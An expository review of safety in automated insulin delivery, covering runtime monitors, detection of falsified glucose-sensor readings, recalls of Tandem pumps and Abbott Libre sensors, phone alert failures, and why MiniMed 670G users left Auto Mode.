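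KnowSafe intervened needlessly in 5.4% of the 11,095 harmless runs and caused no new hazards in them. Glucose also stayed in range in every run against an attacker who knew how KnowSafe worked and backed off whenever an alarm was about to sound, because an attacker that cautious could no longer do much harm.

KnowSafe is designed for glucose that falls by no more than 5 mg/dl and rises by no more than 3 mg/dl in five minutes, which limits how far these results apply to daytime. The readings of 118, 112 and 106 in the earlier example fall faster than that, and a meal can raise glucose much faster. The simulations covered only quiet nights, which these limits suit.

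Later work builds similar checks into the dosing algorithm. The controller in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) learns by trial and error in simulation. Before giving each insulin dose, it tests the dose against a forecast that includes a margin for error.

### When the sensor is wrong

Both of Zhou's monitors measure the patient's state only through the glucose sensor, and their designers assume that the readings are sound or that other software catches faulty ones. Suppose the wearer's true glucose is 90 mg/dl, she has half a unit of insulin on board, and a faulty sensor reports 220. With a β of 1 unit, the monitor treats stopping insulin as unsafe. If the dosing algorithm commanded a stop, the 2021 version would override it and order the maximum dose. With a correct reading, it would allow the stop.

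A monitor that can add insulin does more harm with a bad sensor than one that can only withhold it. A cautious design would let the monitor cut insulin on its own but require a finger-prick blood test before it gives much more than usual. Some sleeping patients would then have high blood sugar for longer, but high blood sugar usually causes harm more slowly than low blood sugar.

Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, tested falsified readings with a real sensor and a simulated patient. A computer calculates the simulated patient's glucose once a minute, and two small pumps mix a fluid with that glucose concentration and push it past a commercial glucose sensor. A phone passes the sensor's readings to OpenAPS, and the computer uses the resulting insulin dose to calculate the next glucose value.

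The researchers then used a phone app to overwrite the readings with higher values for part of the run. OpenAPS commanded more insulin, as it should at those readings. According to Bird and colleagues, sensors usually shut down when readings change abnormally, but this one did not, even when the attack lapsed briefly and the true, lower value came through.

The attack raised the sensor's average error over the run from 3.6% to 18.8%. Bird and colleagues elsewhere cite an average error below 20% as an acceptable standard for these sensors, which the attacked sensor would have met. An error that is large for an hour and absent for the rest of the day can still average below 20%, but an hour of high readings is enough to cause an overdose.

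The experiment used one virtual adult, one 60 g meal and three runs, and the researchers report the increase in insulin but not how low glucose went. The results show that the attack works on a commercial sensor, a finding the researchers reported to its manufacturer, but give little evidence of how often an attack would cause severely low glucose. False readings can also occur without an attacker, since faulty sensors have reached the market.

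Machine learning does not by itself make a dosing algorithm secure. Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2026), in *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, found that a prominent algorithm of this kind was vulnerable to both complete sensor failure and small, prolonged errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested KnowSafe with compromised readings. They added a detector that compared each reading with a prediction and raised an alarm when the differences built up. The software then estimated the patient's glucose from earlier, trusted data. With nobody responding to the alarm, KnowSafe prevented 88.7% of hazards instead of 92.8%, and the share of runs with low glucose rose fivefold, from 0.7% to 3.5%. The test depended on the detector, which caught every simulated attack once the researchers had set its threshold low enough.

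### Telling an attack from a meal

A detector that looks for unexpected glucose readings can confuse a meal with an attack, because readings rise both after a meal and when an attacker slowly raises the reported values. Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish the two in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*.

Their software predicts each sensor reading from the earlier readings, the insulin delivered and the announced meal. It squares the difference between prediction and reading, divides by the normal variance, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 3.84. Suppose the software predicts 140 mg/dl, the sensor reports 149, and the normal variance is 9. The result is 81 ÷ 9 = 9, so the software raises an alarm.

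The threshold was set at 3.84 because ordinary sensor noise exceeds that value 5% of the time. This is a standard choice in statistics, but a sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so the patient would get about 14 false alarms daily. Reducing that to one a week would require a threshold of about 12. An unexpected difference would then need to be nearly 1.8 times as large to set off the alarm, and a slow attack could go on longer before anyone knew.

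Meals make the detection threshold harder to choose, because people misjudge how much carbohydrate they eat. If a patient announces 60 g but eats 75 g, her glucose will rise more than predicted, and a sensitive detector will wrongly report an attack. Tosun and colleagues therefore raise the threshold when a meal starts, collect seven readings over about half an hour, and use them to estimate the true size of the meal. They then correct the prediction and lower the threshold again.

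In their simulation, the patient ate 75 g and announced 60 g, and the software estimated 72 g. They repeated the run with an attack that began with the meal and gradually added 40 mg/dl to the glucose readings. The dosing algorithm kept the reported glucose near its target of 100 mg/dl while true glucose fell dangerously low. The software at first attributed part of the false rise to the meal, which it estimated at 79 g, but it detected the attack soon after it lowered the threshold.

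Keeping the threshold high throughout the meal would also have exposed the attack, but much later, and an attacker could have escaped detection by stopping before the meal ended. The half-hour wait is a compromise that avoids false alarms at dinner but lets a small falsification go undetected during that time.

This result comes from one simulated patient, and the method assumes that she announces every meal on time and misjudges its size by no more than 20 g. Other papers address missed announcements. The method in *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* searches a moving window of recent sensor readings for signs of a meal, and *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) treats a missed announcement as a departure from normal use that should trigger an alert.

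The software may be unable to distinguish a forgotten meal from a falsified glucose reading. The patient needs more insulin after a forgotten meal, but more insulin could kill her if the reading is false. She can find out which has happened with a finger-prick test, or often by remembering whether she ate. If she is awake, an alert that prompts her to check is therefore more useful than one that warns of a possible attack.

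Small falsifications are also hard to detect in other medical devices. *DSTAN-Med* (2026), which presents a detector for hospital monitors and wearable sensors, puts the sensitivity of existing threshold-based clinical alarms below 50% for the mildest falsifications. It also cites an earlier proof that an attacker who partly understands a system can stay below the threshold of a test like the one Tosun and colleagues use.

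### How much simulated patients can prove

Nearly all the evidence for these monitors comes from simulations, and the monitors will probably perform worse in real patients. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested each monitor on the same simulators, without meals or exercise, so a monitor could do very well by learning how the simulator behaves.

The error in KnowSafe's forecasts depended heavily on where they were tested. In the Glucosym simulator, the 30-minute forecast had a typical error of 0.38 mg/dl. In the UVA-Padova simulator, which adds sensor noise, the error was 2.85 mg/dl at 30 minutes and 7.20 mg/dl at two hours. On records from real patients, the typical error was 6.35 mg/dl in one dataset and 7.69 mg/dl in another. These errors are still small enough for the forecasts to be useful, but they are much closer to the UVA-Padova results than to the Glucosym result.

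The researchers reply that they used control software that real patients rely on, patient models that were based on real people or accepted by regulators, and faults like those in actual recalls. They add that it would be unethical to inject dangerous faults into a patient's insulin pump to test a monitor. These are good reasons to start with simulation, but they do not make 92.8% a reliable estimate for real use. The patient records cannot provide one either, because they contain few hazards and do not show how glucose would have responded to a different dose.

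Some parts of a system can be tested more realistically without risk to anyone. Venugopalan and colleagues attached a real insulin pump to a stuffed animal and altered its software to add, drop and change commands. Their check, which compares the commands the pump receives with those the algorithm issued, caught every manipulation and raised no false alarms. It does not depend on the glucose sensor, so a false reading cannot affect its result, but it will pass a harmful dose that the algorithm itself issued. Their system also limits how much insulin the algorithm can deliver, and they too used virtual patients to test those limits. With the limits in place, three virtual patients whose algorithm commanded ten times the insulin they needed still had glucose in range more than 70% of the time on average.

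Niu and Lam reviewed 76 papers on attacks and defences for automated insulin delivery and found no evaluation framework specific to the security of these systems. A rig like Bird's could become part of such a framework, because it can run dangerous scenarios on real sensors. To measure false alarms, researchers could also run a monitor silently beside a working insulin system and record when it would have intervened, without letting it change a dose. A few months of recordings would cover the meals, exercise and poor sleep that the simulations leave out.

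## Two device faults: a pump that stops when its speaker fails and a sensor that reads too low

Manufacturing defects have put dangerous faults into devices that patients were already wearing, which researchers could not ethically do. In 2025, Tandem Diabetes Care warned that some of its insulin pumps could stop delivering insulin because of a failed speaker, regardless of the wearer's glucose level. A few months later, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors were giving falsely low readings, which can lead a person or a pump to withhold insulin that the body needs.

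Most of the evidence comes from notices by manufacturers and regulators. These are good sources on what failed and what users should do about it. They are much less useful for estimating risk, because they give the number of reports that reached the manufacturer but seldom the number of devices in use.

### How a broken speaker stops insulin

Tandem's t:slim X2 pump is for people aged two and over, and many of the affected models run Control-IQ, the company's automated dosing software. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), a letter to customers dated 22 July, explains why the pump stops. Its software measures the current through the speaker while the speaker is in use. If the current is outside a preset range, the software treats the speaker as broken and reports "Malfunction 16". The pump then stops delivering insulin and no longer works. It also loses contact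 with the glucose sensor and with Tandem's phone app.

Certain versions of the speaker have a wiring problem that makes this happen more often. *FDA recall Z-2343-2025*, a copy of the FDA's enforcement record, lists them as revisions A and B and notes that the malfunction prevents audible alerts. The wearer therefore has to notice without an audible alert that the pump has stopped. She then needs to switch to a back-up such as an insulin pen, check her glucose regularly and ask Tandem for a new pump.

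A speaker carries current only when it is making a sound, so a pump may well detect the fault when it activates the speaker for an alert. If that alert was for high glucose, the pump stops insulin when the wearer needs more.

Unlike a low-glucose suspension, Malfunction 16 can begin at any glucose level, and the pump never restarts. Suppose it happens at 11 p.m. to someone who needs 0.8 units of basal insulin an hour, and she finds out at 7 a.m. By then she has missed 6.4 units, and her ketones may have begun to rise. If each unit lowers her glucose by 40 mg/dl, her glucose will eventually be about 256 mg/dl higher than it would have been, unless she replaces the insulin.

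Tandem had received reports of 700 adverse events and 59 injuries, but no reports of death. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025), a news item from the American College of Physicians, explains that these adverse events were confirmed high glucose levels, events requiring medical intervention, or both. If the injuries are among the 700 events, about one event in twelve involved an injury. If some wearers noticed the fault in time to avoid high glucose, there must have been more than 700 malfunctions. Neither Tandem's letter nor the FDA's notice gives the number of affected pumps, so nobody can calculate a wearer's risk from these figures.

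The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* notice classes this as the most serious type of recall, one where continued use may cause serious injury or death. It still tells people to keep using an affected pump, with a back-up ready, until a Malfunction 16 occurs. Taking away every affected pump would also have interrupted treatment for the many people whose speakers still worked, so the FDA accepted a known fault, with precautions, to keep the insulin going. The pump's own software, by contrast, stops insulin delivery when it detects a broken speaker.

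### Should a pump that cannot sound an alarm keep dosing?

Neither Tandem nor the FDA explains why the pump stops when its speaker fails, so any argument for or against the design has to start from the purpose of the alarms.

A pump uses sound to report problems it cannot fix, such as a blocked tube, an empty reservoir or low blood sugar that needs treating with sugar. If the speaker fails and the pump keeps dosing, the wearer may take its silence to mean that all is well, perhaps for weeks. A stopped pump is harder to overlook for that long, and the wearer has to replace it. It also cannot give an overdose. Too much insulin can kill faster than too little, so a designer who must choose one response in advance, for every wearer at every hour, has some reason to make the pump stop.

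The case looks weaker once each problem that an alarm might have reported is considered separately:

| What else happens that night | Pump keeps dosing | Pump stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No harm | No insulin until she notices |
| The tube blocks | No insulin until she notices | No insulin until she notices |
| An earlier dose pulls her glucose down | Automation cuts basal insulin, but she may miss the alarm to eat | Basal insulin stops, and she may still miss the alarm to eat |
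| The pump or algorithm gives too much insulin | The overdose may continue unheard | The overdose ends |

If a tube is blocked and she misses the alarm, the worst result is that she goes without insulin and doesn't know it. Malfunction 16 produces that result every time. If an earlier dose is lowering her glucose, a low-glucose pump would have cut her basal insulin even with a broken speaker. Stopping the pump is clearly better only in the last row, where a second, more dangerous fault happens before she gets a new pump.

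Suppose, for illustration, that she needs an audible alarm once a month and that a replacement pump takes two days to arrive. If the pump kept running without its speaker, she would miss an alarm in roughly one speaker failure out of fifteen, whereas a pump that stops would interrupt her insulin every time. Real figures could change this comparison a good deal, particularly for someone who has frequent lows and cannot feel them, but stopping would be the better choice only if it prevented much worse harm than it caused.

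The reasoning behind the stop also has a problem. A pump with a broken speaker is unsafe because its wearer might not hear a warning, but stopping the pump is safe only if she notices and acts. The broken speaker makes her less likely to notice, especially at night.

A limited fallback seems better for most wearers. The pump could continue the preset basal rate, refuse unusually large doses, and vibrate and show a message until someone responds. It could stop after perhaps twelve hours, or sooner if it detected a second fault. Without a limit, people might get used to the vibration and put off replacing the pump. A wearer could still sleep through a low because the pump could not sound an alarm, so a person with frequent severe lows might reasonably want a different setting. Nobody appears to have compared the two designs in a trial, and the 700 reports cannot replace one because they include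 people harmed by the stop but not people protected by it.

### What the correction changes

Tandem's remedy is a software update that should detect speaker failure earlier and add persistent vibration alerts. The vibration addresses the most obvious weakness, which is that a broken speaker can't sound a warning about its own failure. It may still fail to wake someone whose pump is lying beside her under a duvet. Earlier detection helps if it gives her time to replace the pump before insulin stops, but if the software only declares the malfunction sooner, her insulin will also stop sooner. Tandem's description does not make clear which will happen, and neither change, as described, would keep the insulin running after the speaker fails.

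HPRA's *Tandem t:slim X2 Insulin Pump* (2025), a safety notice from the Irish medicines regulator dated 16 December, described the update as still expected "in the coming months". The American distributor AdaptHealth's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025) describes it as already released, although the FDA's notice still describes it as planned. In Ireland, one notice went to users under 18 and customers whose pumps had been in use for less than two years, and another went to everyone else. If the user is a small child, a parent has to notice that the pump has stopped, and the parent may be in another room.

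Until the update, Tandem's main precaution was to ask customers to run its t:slim app on their phones with notifications switched on, so that the app would notify them of a malfunction. In the same letter, Tandem warns that Malfunction 16 cuts communication between the pump and the app. The pump could send a last message before the connection drops, or the app could raise an alert when it loses the connection, but Tandem does not explain how customers would be notified.

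Tandem also recommended that people with a Dexcom sensor use the separate Dexcom app. The app receives readings directly from the sensor, so it can still warn of high glucose after the pump has stopped. But the alert sounds only once the user's glucose has risen, which may be some hours later.

In an announcement about an earlier recall, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported that its iPhone app could drain this pump's battery quickly and shut the pump down sooner than expected. Some customers still had the problem after an update came out. A second device can make a warning more likely to arrive, but connecting it to the pump can cause failures that the pump alone would not have.

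### A sensor that reports false lows

The speaker fault stopped insulin directly, whereas the sensor fault produced a wrong reading on which a person or an algorithm then based a reasonable decision. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could read lower than the wearer's true glucose. It traced the fault to one of several production lines and said it had fixed the problem. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half of them had already been used or had expired.

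Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2025), the letter to customers, adds that the company learned of the fault through reports from users. Some had presumably noticed that the readings did not match how they felt or the result of a blood test. Abbott told people to stop using affected sensors immediately and offered free replacements. It also advised them to use a blood glucose meter whenever a reading did not fit their symptoms or expectations.

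Suppose the wearer's true glucose is 180 mg/dl but her sensor reads 60. She responds in ways that would be sensible if the reading were right. First she eats 15 g of fast-acting carbohydrate, as she has learned to do. If 10 g raises her glucose by 40 mg/dl, she is now heading for 240. She then eats a 30 g snack and, because she believes she is low, skips the 3 units of insulin that would normally cover it. The snack could add another 120 mg/dl, taking her to 360.

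Abbott's warning concerns readings that stay too low "over an extended period". The duration matters because one skipped dose usually leaves a person with high glucose for an afternoon, while skipping or delaying insulin for days can lead to ketoacidosis. Thirst or tiredness might prompt the person to test their blood, but this is less likely if they have impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. People with this condition are used to low readings without symptoms, so feeling fine gives them little reason to doubt the sensor.

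### What a false low does to an automated system

An automated system can make the same mistake without asking the wearer. The harm depends on the kind of error, which Abbott and the FDA do not describe in detail.

Suppose the sensor always reads 80 mg/dl too low and the algorithm aims for 110. When the algorithm has brought the reported glucose to 110, true glucose is 190. The wearer is slightly hyperglycaemic all day, and no alarm sounds because the reported value is on target. She still gets some insulin, though too little, and if her true glucose climbs to 300, the sensor will read 220 and the algorithm will respond.

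A sensor that stays near 60 whatever her true glucose is would be far more dangerous. The algorithm would keep cutting or stopping her insulin. A simple low-glucose pump would restart basal delivery after two hours, but it might stop again if the reading was still low. The low alarm might also wake her, and she would eat sugar while the pump was withholding insulin. The rule-based monitor that Zhou and colleagues built would make things worse, because when the reading is below a set minimum, it treats every command except stopping insulin as unsafe.

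The readings could reveal this second kind of error. If a pump has withheld insulin for two hours and the wearer has eaten, her glucose should be rising. A reading that is still 60 suggests either that a lot of insulin is active or that the sensor is wrong, and the pump's dosing record can help show which is more likely. A request for a finger-prick test would then be more useful than another low-glucose alarm. She might sleep through the request, so the device would also need a limit on how long it could withhold insulin based on one sensor.

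In September 2024, the FDA also announced a recall of other Libre 3 sensors that could read falsely high, with two reported injuries, according to ACP (2024). A falsely high reading carries the same danger of overdose as a deliberately falsified one. Designers therefore can't make a pump safe by assuming that a faulty sensor will always err in the same direction.

### Who the false lows harmed

By 14 November 2025, Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, none in the United States. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* notice gives a later count of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, as of 7 January 2026. The FDA classified the action as a Class I recall, its most serious type, on 4 February 2026. Publicity often prompts people to report earlier events, so the 124 additional injuries do not necessarily mean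 that people were still wearing faulty sensors after the warning.

Abbott describes the events and deaths as "potentially associated" with the fault, while the FDA writes "associated". Neither wording establishes that a false reading caused any particular death. The notices don't provide the evidence an investigator would need to show that, which includes the person's sensor record, a separate measurement of their true glucose, and some account of what the person or the pump did next.

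The US figures allow a very rough estimate of how often people reported serious harm. If people had used at most 1.5 million of the American sensors, the 57 US reports amount to at least one for every 26,000 or so. The true rate of harm could be much higher, since many people never report an injury or never connect it with a sensor. It would also be higher among people whose sensor was faulty, as only some sensors from the production line read low. Most of the reports came from other countries, for which Abbott's announcement gives no sensor count.

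It is unclear from the notices whether any of the people harmed were using automated insulin delivery, but people were using the same type of sensor to control insulin automatically. Abbott lists the iLet, Omnipod 5, t:slim X2 and twiist systems as partners for the Libre 3 Plus. On Abbott's Canadian product page, *FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus sensor*, the recall notice appears directly above a description of an automated system that adjusts insulin based on the sensor's readings. One person could have had both an affected sensor and a t:slim X2 with an affected speaker.

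But the harmful decisions that Abbott and the FDA describe are all ones a person could make: eating too much carbohydrate, or skipping or delaying insulin. Abbott's letter mentions connected insulin devices only to explain where their users can find the sensor's serial number. NHS North East London's *Important Field Safety Notice* warns more broadly of "changes to insulin dosing", which could include changes made by an algorithm, although the notice does not mention one. Because of how automated systems work, a false low can make them withhold insulin. It is unproven that this injured or killed anyone in this case, but the published totals cannot rule it out.

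This gap matters for design. If most of the injured people were dosing by hand, clearer advice about blood tests might prevent many future cases. If a large share used automated systems, the pumps need better ways to detect false low readings. Regulators could find out by asking that each injury report name the pump and dosing software, and by publishing the totals separately.

### Alerts that never reach the patient

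Tandem's advice to rely on phone notifications came five months after the FDA warned that such notifications can fail. In a safety communication of 5 February 2025, the FDA (2025) described reports from users of glucose monitors, insulin pumps and automated dosing systems who did not receive or hear alerts from their phones. Some believed they had set the alerts up correctly. According to the American Hospital Association's summary of the warning (2025), some of these cases may have contributed to severe low or high glucose, ketoacidosis and death.

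The phone can silence an alert in several ordinary ways. ACP's *FDA warns about smartphone systems, glucose tests* (2025) lists notification permissions and the "do not disturb" and "focus" modes. The FDA also named car audio and wireless earphones, which can change the volume of alerts or prevent their delivery, and operating system updates that the medical app does not support. A person might fall asleep listening to a podcast on wireless earphones and take them out during the night. If the phone is still sending sound to them, she may not hear a low-glucose alarm.

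All of this can happen without a fault in the sensor, the algorithm or the pump. The app may send the alert correctly but be unable to detect that nobody heard it, and the pump then carries on as though the warning had worked. In Malfunction 16, by contrast, the pump detects that it cannot make a sound and stops everything. An app could improve on both by prompting the wearer to acknowledge urgent alerts. If she did not respond within a few minutes, the pump could sound its own alarm or the app could contact someone else. The pump would not need to stop insulin just because she had not responded.

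The FDA leaves most of the work to users, advising them to turn off automatic operating-system updates, install a new version only after confirming that their diabetes app supports it, and check alert settings after updating or connecting a new accessory. Delaying updates is sensible for alerts, but it may leave a phone easier to attack because updates also fix security flaws. Users also need to check their settings more than once. Courtney Lias, director of an FDA office for diagnostic products, warned in remarks published by Drug Topics that hardware or software changes can interrupt these devices even after they have been configured correctly.

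The American Hospital Association says the FDA is working with manufacturers to ensure that alert configurations are evaluated before use. An automatic test would be more dependable than relying on the patient to remember to check. After each phone update or new connection, the app could play a short test alarm and prompt the patient to confirm that she heard it. This would detect a muted phone or earphones she had forgotten were connected, but not a focus mode set to start at 11 p.m., unless the app could also read the phone's schedule.

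A dedicated device isn't affected by a phone's settings, but it can still go silent. The American College of Physicians' September 2025 news item on Tandem's pumps also reported speaker problems in a glucose monitoring system. When the speaker breaks in a monitor that only displays readings and sounds alarms, the fault cannot cut off the wearer's insulin, but she may not discover it until she has missed an alarm.

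## The MiniMed 670G: an insulin system that often handed control back

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in September 2016, was the first commercial hybrid closed-loop system. Its Auto Mode adjusted basal insulin using the sensor's readings, while the wearer entered carbohydrates and finger-prick readings for boluses. Unlike Tandem's pump with a broken speaker, the 670G kept delivering insulin when it detected a problem. It switched to a fixed rate, prompted the wearer to help and, if the problem continued, left her to manage the pump herself. In two clinic studies, about a third of users stopped using Auto Mode within a year.

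### How the pump left automatic mode

Medtronic's *Safe Basal*, a help page for users, describes the fixed rate. The pump calculates it from the wearer's past insulin delivery and does not adjust it to her current glucose. Five conditions start it:

| Condition | What the wearer has to do |
|---|---|
| Minimum insulin delivery for 2½ hours | Enter a finger-prick reading |
| Maximum insulin delivery for 4 hours | Enter a finger-prick reading |
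| The sensor may be reading too low | Enter a finger-prick reading |
| A finger-prick reading differs from the sensor by 35% or more | Enter another reading, or calibrate the sensor |
| No sensor reading for more than 5 minutes | Nothing if the signal returns; calibrate if the calibration has expired |

If the problem remains after 90 minutes, the pump enters Manual Mode and works like an ordinary insulin pump.

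Prolonged high glucose also ends Auto Mode. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, a trial of two mealtime insulins, puts the limits at above 300 mg/dl for one hour or above 250 mg/dl for three. Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode* lists this separately from the 90-minute limit, so the pump apparently leaves Auto Mode without a Safe Basal period first. That list is for the 770G, which FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* describes as a Bluetooth version of the 670G. The 770G also leaves Auto Mode if the wearer turns the sensor off or doesn't clear a message about suspended insulin within four hours. If an alarm resets the pump, the wearer has to turn Auto Mode back on and wait through a five-hour warm-up.

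These limits help protect the wearer when a sensor or tube fails. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 60 mg/dl all night, whatever the wearer's true glucose, and the algorithm cuts her insulin to its minimum at 11 p.m. At 1.30 a.m. the 670G starts Safe Basal and prompts her for a finger-prick test. If she sleeps through the prompt, the pump enters Manual Mode at 3 a.m. and delivers her programmed basal rate. Her insulin resumes without her help after two and a half hours, instead of in the morning. Four hours at maximum delivery can mean that a tube is blocked or that the sensor reads too high.

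But the pump follows the same steps when the sensor is accurate. If an evening run has left the patient's glucose low, Safe Basal gives her more insulin than the algorithm would have.

The insulin trial recorded 1,194 exits from Auto Mode. Prolonged high glucose caused 30% of them, 16% occurred because the system had delivered insulin at its maximum rate for too long, and 12% because it had delivered at its minimum rate for too long. Users turned Auto Mode off themselves in 14% of cases, and most of the remaining exits had no identified cause. So in nearly half of all exits, the user took over when their glucose had been very high or the algorithm had been giving its maximum dose for hours.

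### What the wearer does not know when she takes over

Suppose the pump leaves Auto Mode when the wearer's glucose is 310 mg/dl. Her target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40, so she appears to need 5 units. But for the past four hours the algorithm has been giving her 2 units an hour instead of her usual 0.8, an extra 4.8 units in total. If 2 of those are still active, the right dose is 3 units, and a dose of 5 would take her glucose down to 30.

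But if the tube has come loose, none of that extra insulin has reached her body, and she needs at least 5 units by injection. The pump's delivery record and her glucose reading could be the same in both cases, so she has to check the infusion set and test for ketones, possibly at 3 a.m.

Medtronic's *Returning to Auto Mode* warns that the algorithm does not count insulin given by pen or syringe, so it could deliver too much. The pump can also return to Auto Mode by itself once the original problem has cleared. A wearer who correctly injects 5 units could therefore get more insulin from the pump as if she had injected none. Medtronic advises asking a health professional how long to wait before using Auto Mode again, and it is best to ask before an emergency.

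Leaving Auto Mode can also remove a protection against low glucose. According to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*, a user who wants the pump to suspend insulin when glucose is low has to turn that feature on in a settings screen after the exit. If she sleeps through the exit, she may have less protection for the rest of the night than the suspension group had in ASPIRE, a trial published three years before the 670G was approved.

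Lack of practice is also a problem, especially for people who seldom use the pump. Turner, Bowen and Moxham-Bettridge (2025), in *A heuristics matrix for evaluating the learnability of safety critical medical systems*, assessed the 770G against design principles for several kinds of user. They found that the wearer and regular carers were often well supported, but that people who rarely used the pump might struggle with it in an emergency. They did not test the pump with users, so the assessment identifies likely difficulties but not how often people fail. Rare users include teachers and grandparents. The wearer may also become a rare user of Manual Mode if Auto Mode works for months without trouble.

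### Who stopped using Auto Mode

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 for up to a year. Of the 68 with data from the first week, 67 started Auto Mode. At least 22 of the 79 (28%) had stopped using it by three months, and 26 (33%) had stopped at 12 months. Sixteen of those 26 blamed sensor problems, three had trouble getting supplies, three feared hypoglycaemia, and the others preferred injections or stopped because of sports.

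Young people used Auto Mode less over time. Berget, Messer and colleagues (2020), in *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real‐world*, followed 92 users with an average age of about 16. Their time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months. By then 28 of them had stopped using it, so the other 64 must still have been using it about 70% of the time or slightly more.

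According to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019), 21 of the 28 who stopped also gave up their glucose sensor. Without it, they lost low-glucose alarms and automatic suspension as well as automatic dosing. If they gave up the sensor because of the work of staying in Auto Mode, the safety rules left some of them with less protection than a simpler sensor and pump would have given.

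Messer, Berget and colleagues (2020), in *Real world hybrid closed-loop discontinuation*, surveyed those who had stopped, from the same group of 92. Respondents rated difficulty with calibrations, the number of alarms, and the time needed to make the system work as the worst problems. The odds of stopping were 2.7 times higher for each additional percentage point of glycated haemoglobin at the start (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.3). The exit rules may explain part of this. People with higher glucose have the most to gain from automation, but they reach the 250 and 300 mg/dl limits more often, so the rules may have interrupted it most for them.

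Goodwin and colleagues reported similar problems at a conference in 2019. According to Endocrine Today's *Technology snags may limit adoption of current hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery system* (2019), they followed 83 patients aged 6 to 25 who had all used pumps and sensors before. The dropout rate was 38%, although only 19% were described as having completely stopped using Auto Mode, mostly because of sensor problems or forced exits. Other patients used it 10% to 90% of the time. Among those who continued and had earlier records, glycated haemoglobin was 0.27 percentage points lower at six months, but the improvement did not last.

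Those numbers are less reliable than the published ones. medwireNews' *Real-world data highlight closed-loop frustrations for youth users* (2019) gives 93 patients instead of 83, and the two figures for stopping are hard to reconcile. According to Drug Delivery Business' *Medtronic responds to usability concerns for its MiniMed 670G insulin pump*, the company replied that it had since made many enhancements that would probably reduce the problems. Goodwin himself said a newer sensor caused fewer forced exits.

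Better training may help without any change to the pump. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents switched from injections to the 670G with structured training. They used the sensor for a median of 92% of the time, and nobody dropped out during three months of follow-up. But three months is too short to show whether they would persist, since most of those who gave up in Berget's group did so after the third month.

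Clinics could use the exits to find people who need help. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* suggests looking at exits and use of the algorithm in the first one to three months, before many of those who are struggling give up.

### Two severe lows after a lost connection

A handover can also happen because the devices lose contact. In an early Cambridge system, a hand-held computer calculated a new insulin rate every 12 minutes and sent it wirelessly to the pump. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) pooled two randomised crossover trials in which 24 adults and 16 adolescents used the system overnight at home. The system kept their glucose between 70 and 144 mg/dl for 59% of the night, compared with 41% when they used a sensor and an ordinary pump. The median time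 below 70 mg/dl fell from 2.9% to 1.9%.

Two adults, both with a history of not feeling their lows, had severe hypoglycaemia during the closed-loop period. In each case the wireless link to the pump had failed about an hour before, and by then the algorithm had already suspended insulin because it predicted a low. Thabit and colleagues think exercise during the day contributed to one low. The other probably followed a mistake during an overnight change of infusion set, which delivered too much insulin. Both people recovered fully.

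The lost connection probably did little to cause these lows, since the algorithm was already withholding insulin and could do nothing more. Even if a pump had restarted at 0.8 units an hour when the link failed, an hour of basal insulin would eventually have lowered glucose by about 32 mg/dl, mostly later.

The timing may still be more than coincidence. Interruptions happened about once every five nights, so if they were unrelated to severe lows, both lows would fall on interrupted nights only about 4% of the time. A set change might link the two, because it can deliver extra insulin and also disturb the pump's connection, although Thabit and colleagues don't suggest this.

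Either way, both people needed sugar, which a working wireless connection could not have supplied. The glucose monitor had its own low-glucose alarm, initially set at 63 mg/dl, and users could change that threshold. The paper does not report whether the alarm sounded or whether anyone heard it. Those details would be more useful for preventing such events than the state of the wireless link.

### Falling back without waking the patient

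Later Cambridge trials built a fallback into the pump itself. Under the protocol in *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control combined with pump suspension*, the pump returns to its programmed basal rate within 30 minutes if sensor readings stop. If the closed loop fails but the sensor still works, the pump can suspend insulin for low glucose on its own. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin delivery*, a protocol for children and adolescents, uses the same return to the basal rate when the phone running the algorithm is out of range. Patients don't have to wake up and change a setting for these fallbacks to work, whereas they did after the 670G left automated mode.

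Open-source systems such as OpenAPS and Loop build a fallback into each command. The software sets a temporary basal rate that lasts about 30 minutes and replaces it as new readings arrive. If the phone's battery dies, the last temporary rate expires and the pump returns to its programmed basal rate.

This limits the harm from a lost connection. Suppose the last command raised the wearer's basal rate from 0.8 to 2 units an hour. After 30 minutes she has had 0.6 extra units, which lower her glucose by about 24 mg/dl. If the last command stopped her insulin, she misses 0.4 units, and her glucose rises by about 16 mg/dl.

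The expiry cannot reverse a large bolus or help if the tube is blocked. The programmed rate may also be out of date, since a person whose basal insulin has been automatic for a year has had little reason to check it. Clinics would do well to review that rate regularly, even for patients whose automation works well.

Lost connections are common enough for this to matter. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* open-source system, 27% of the problems users reported were with connectivity and communication. Loop still adjusted basal insulin for a median of at least 83% of the time among the 481 people who supplied data for six months. The figure in Berget's group was only 51%, but people who choose an open-source system are probably more committed than the average teenager in a clinic, so the difference is weak evidence about the designs.

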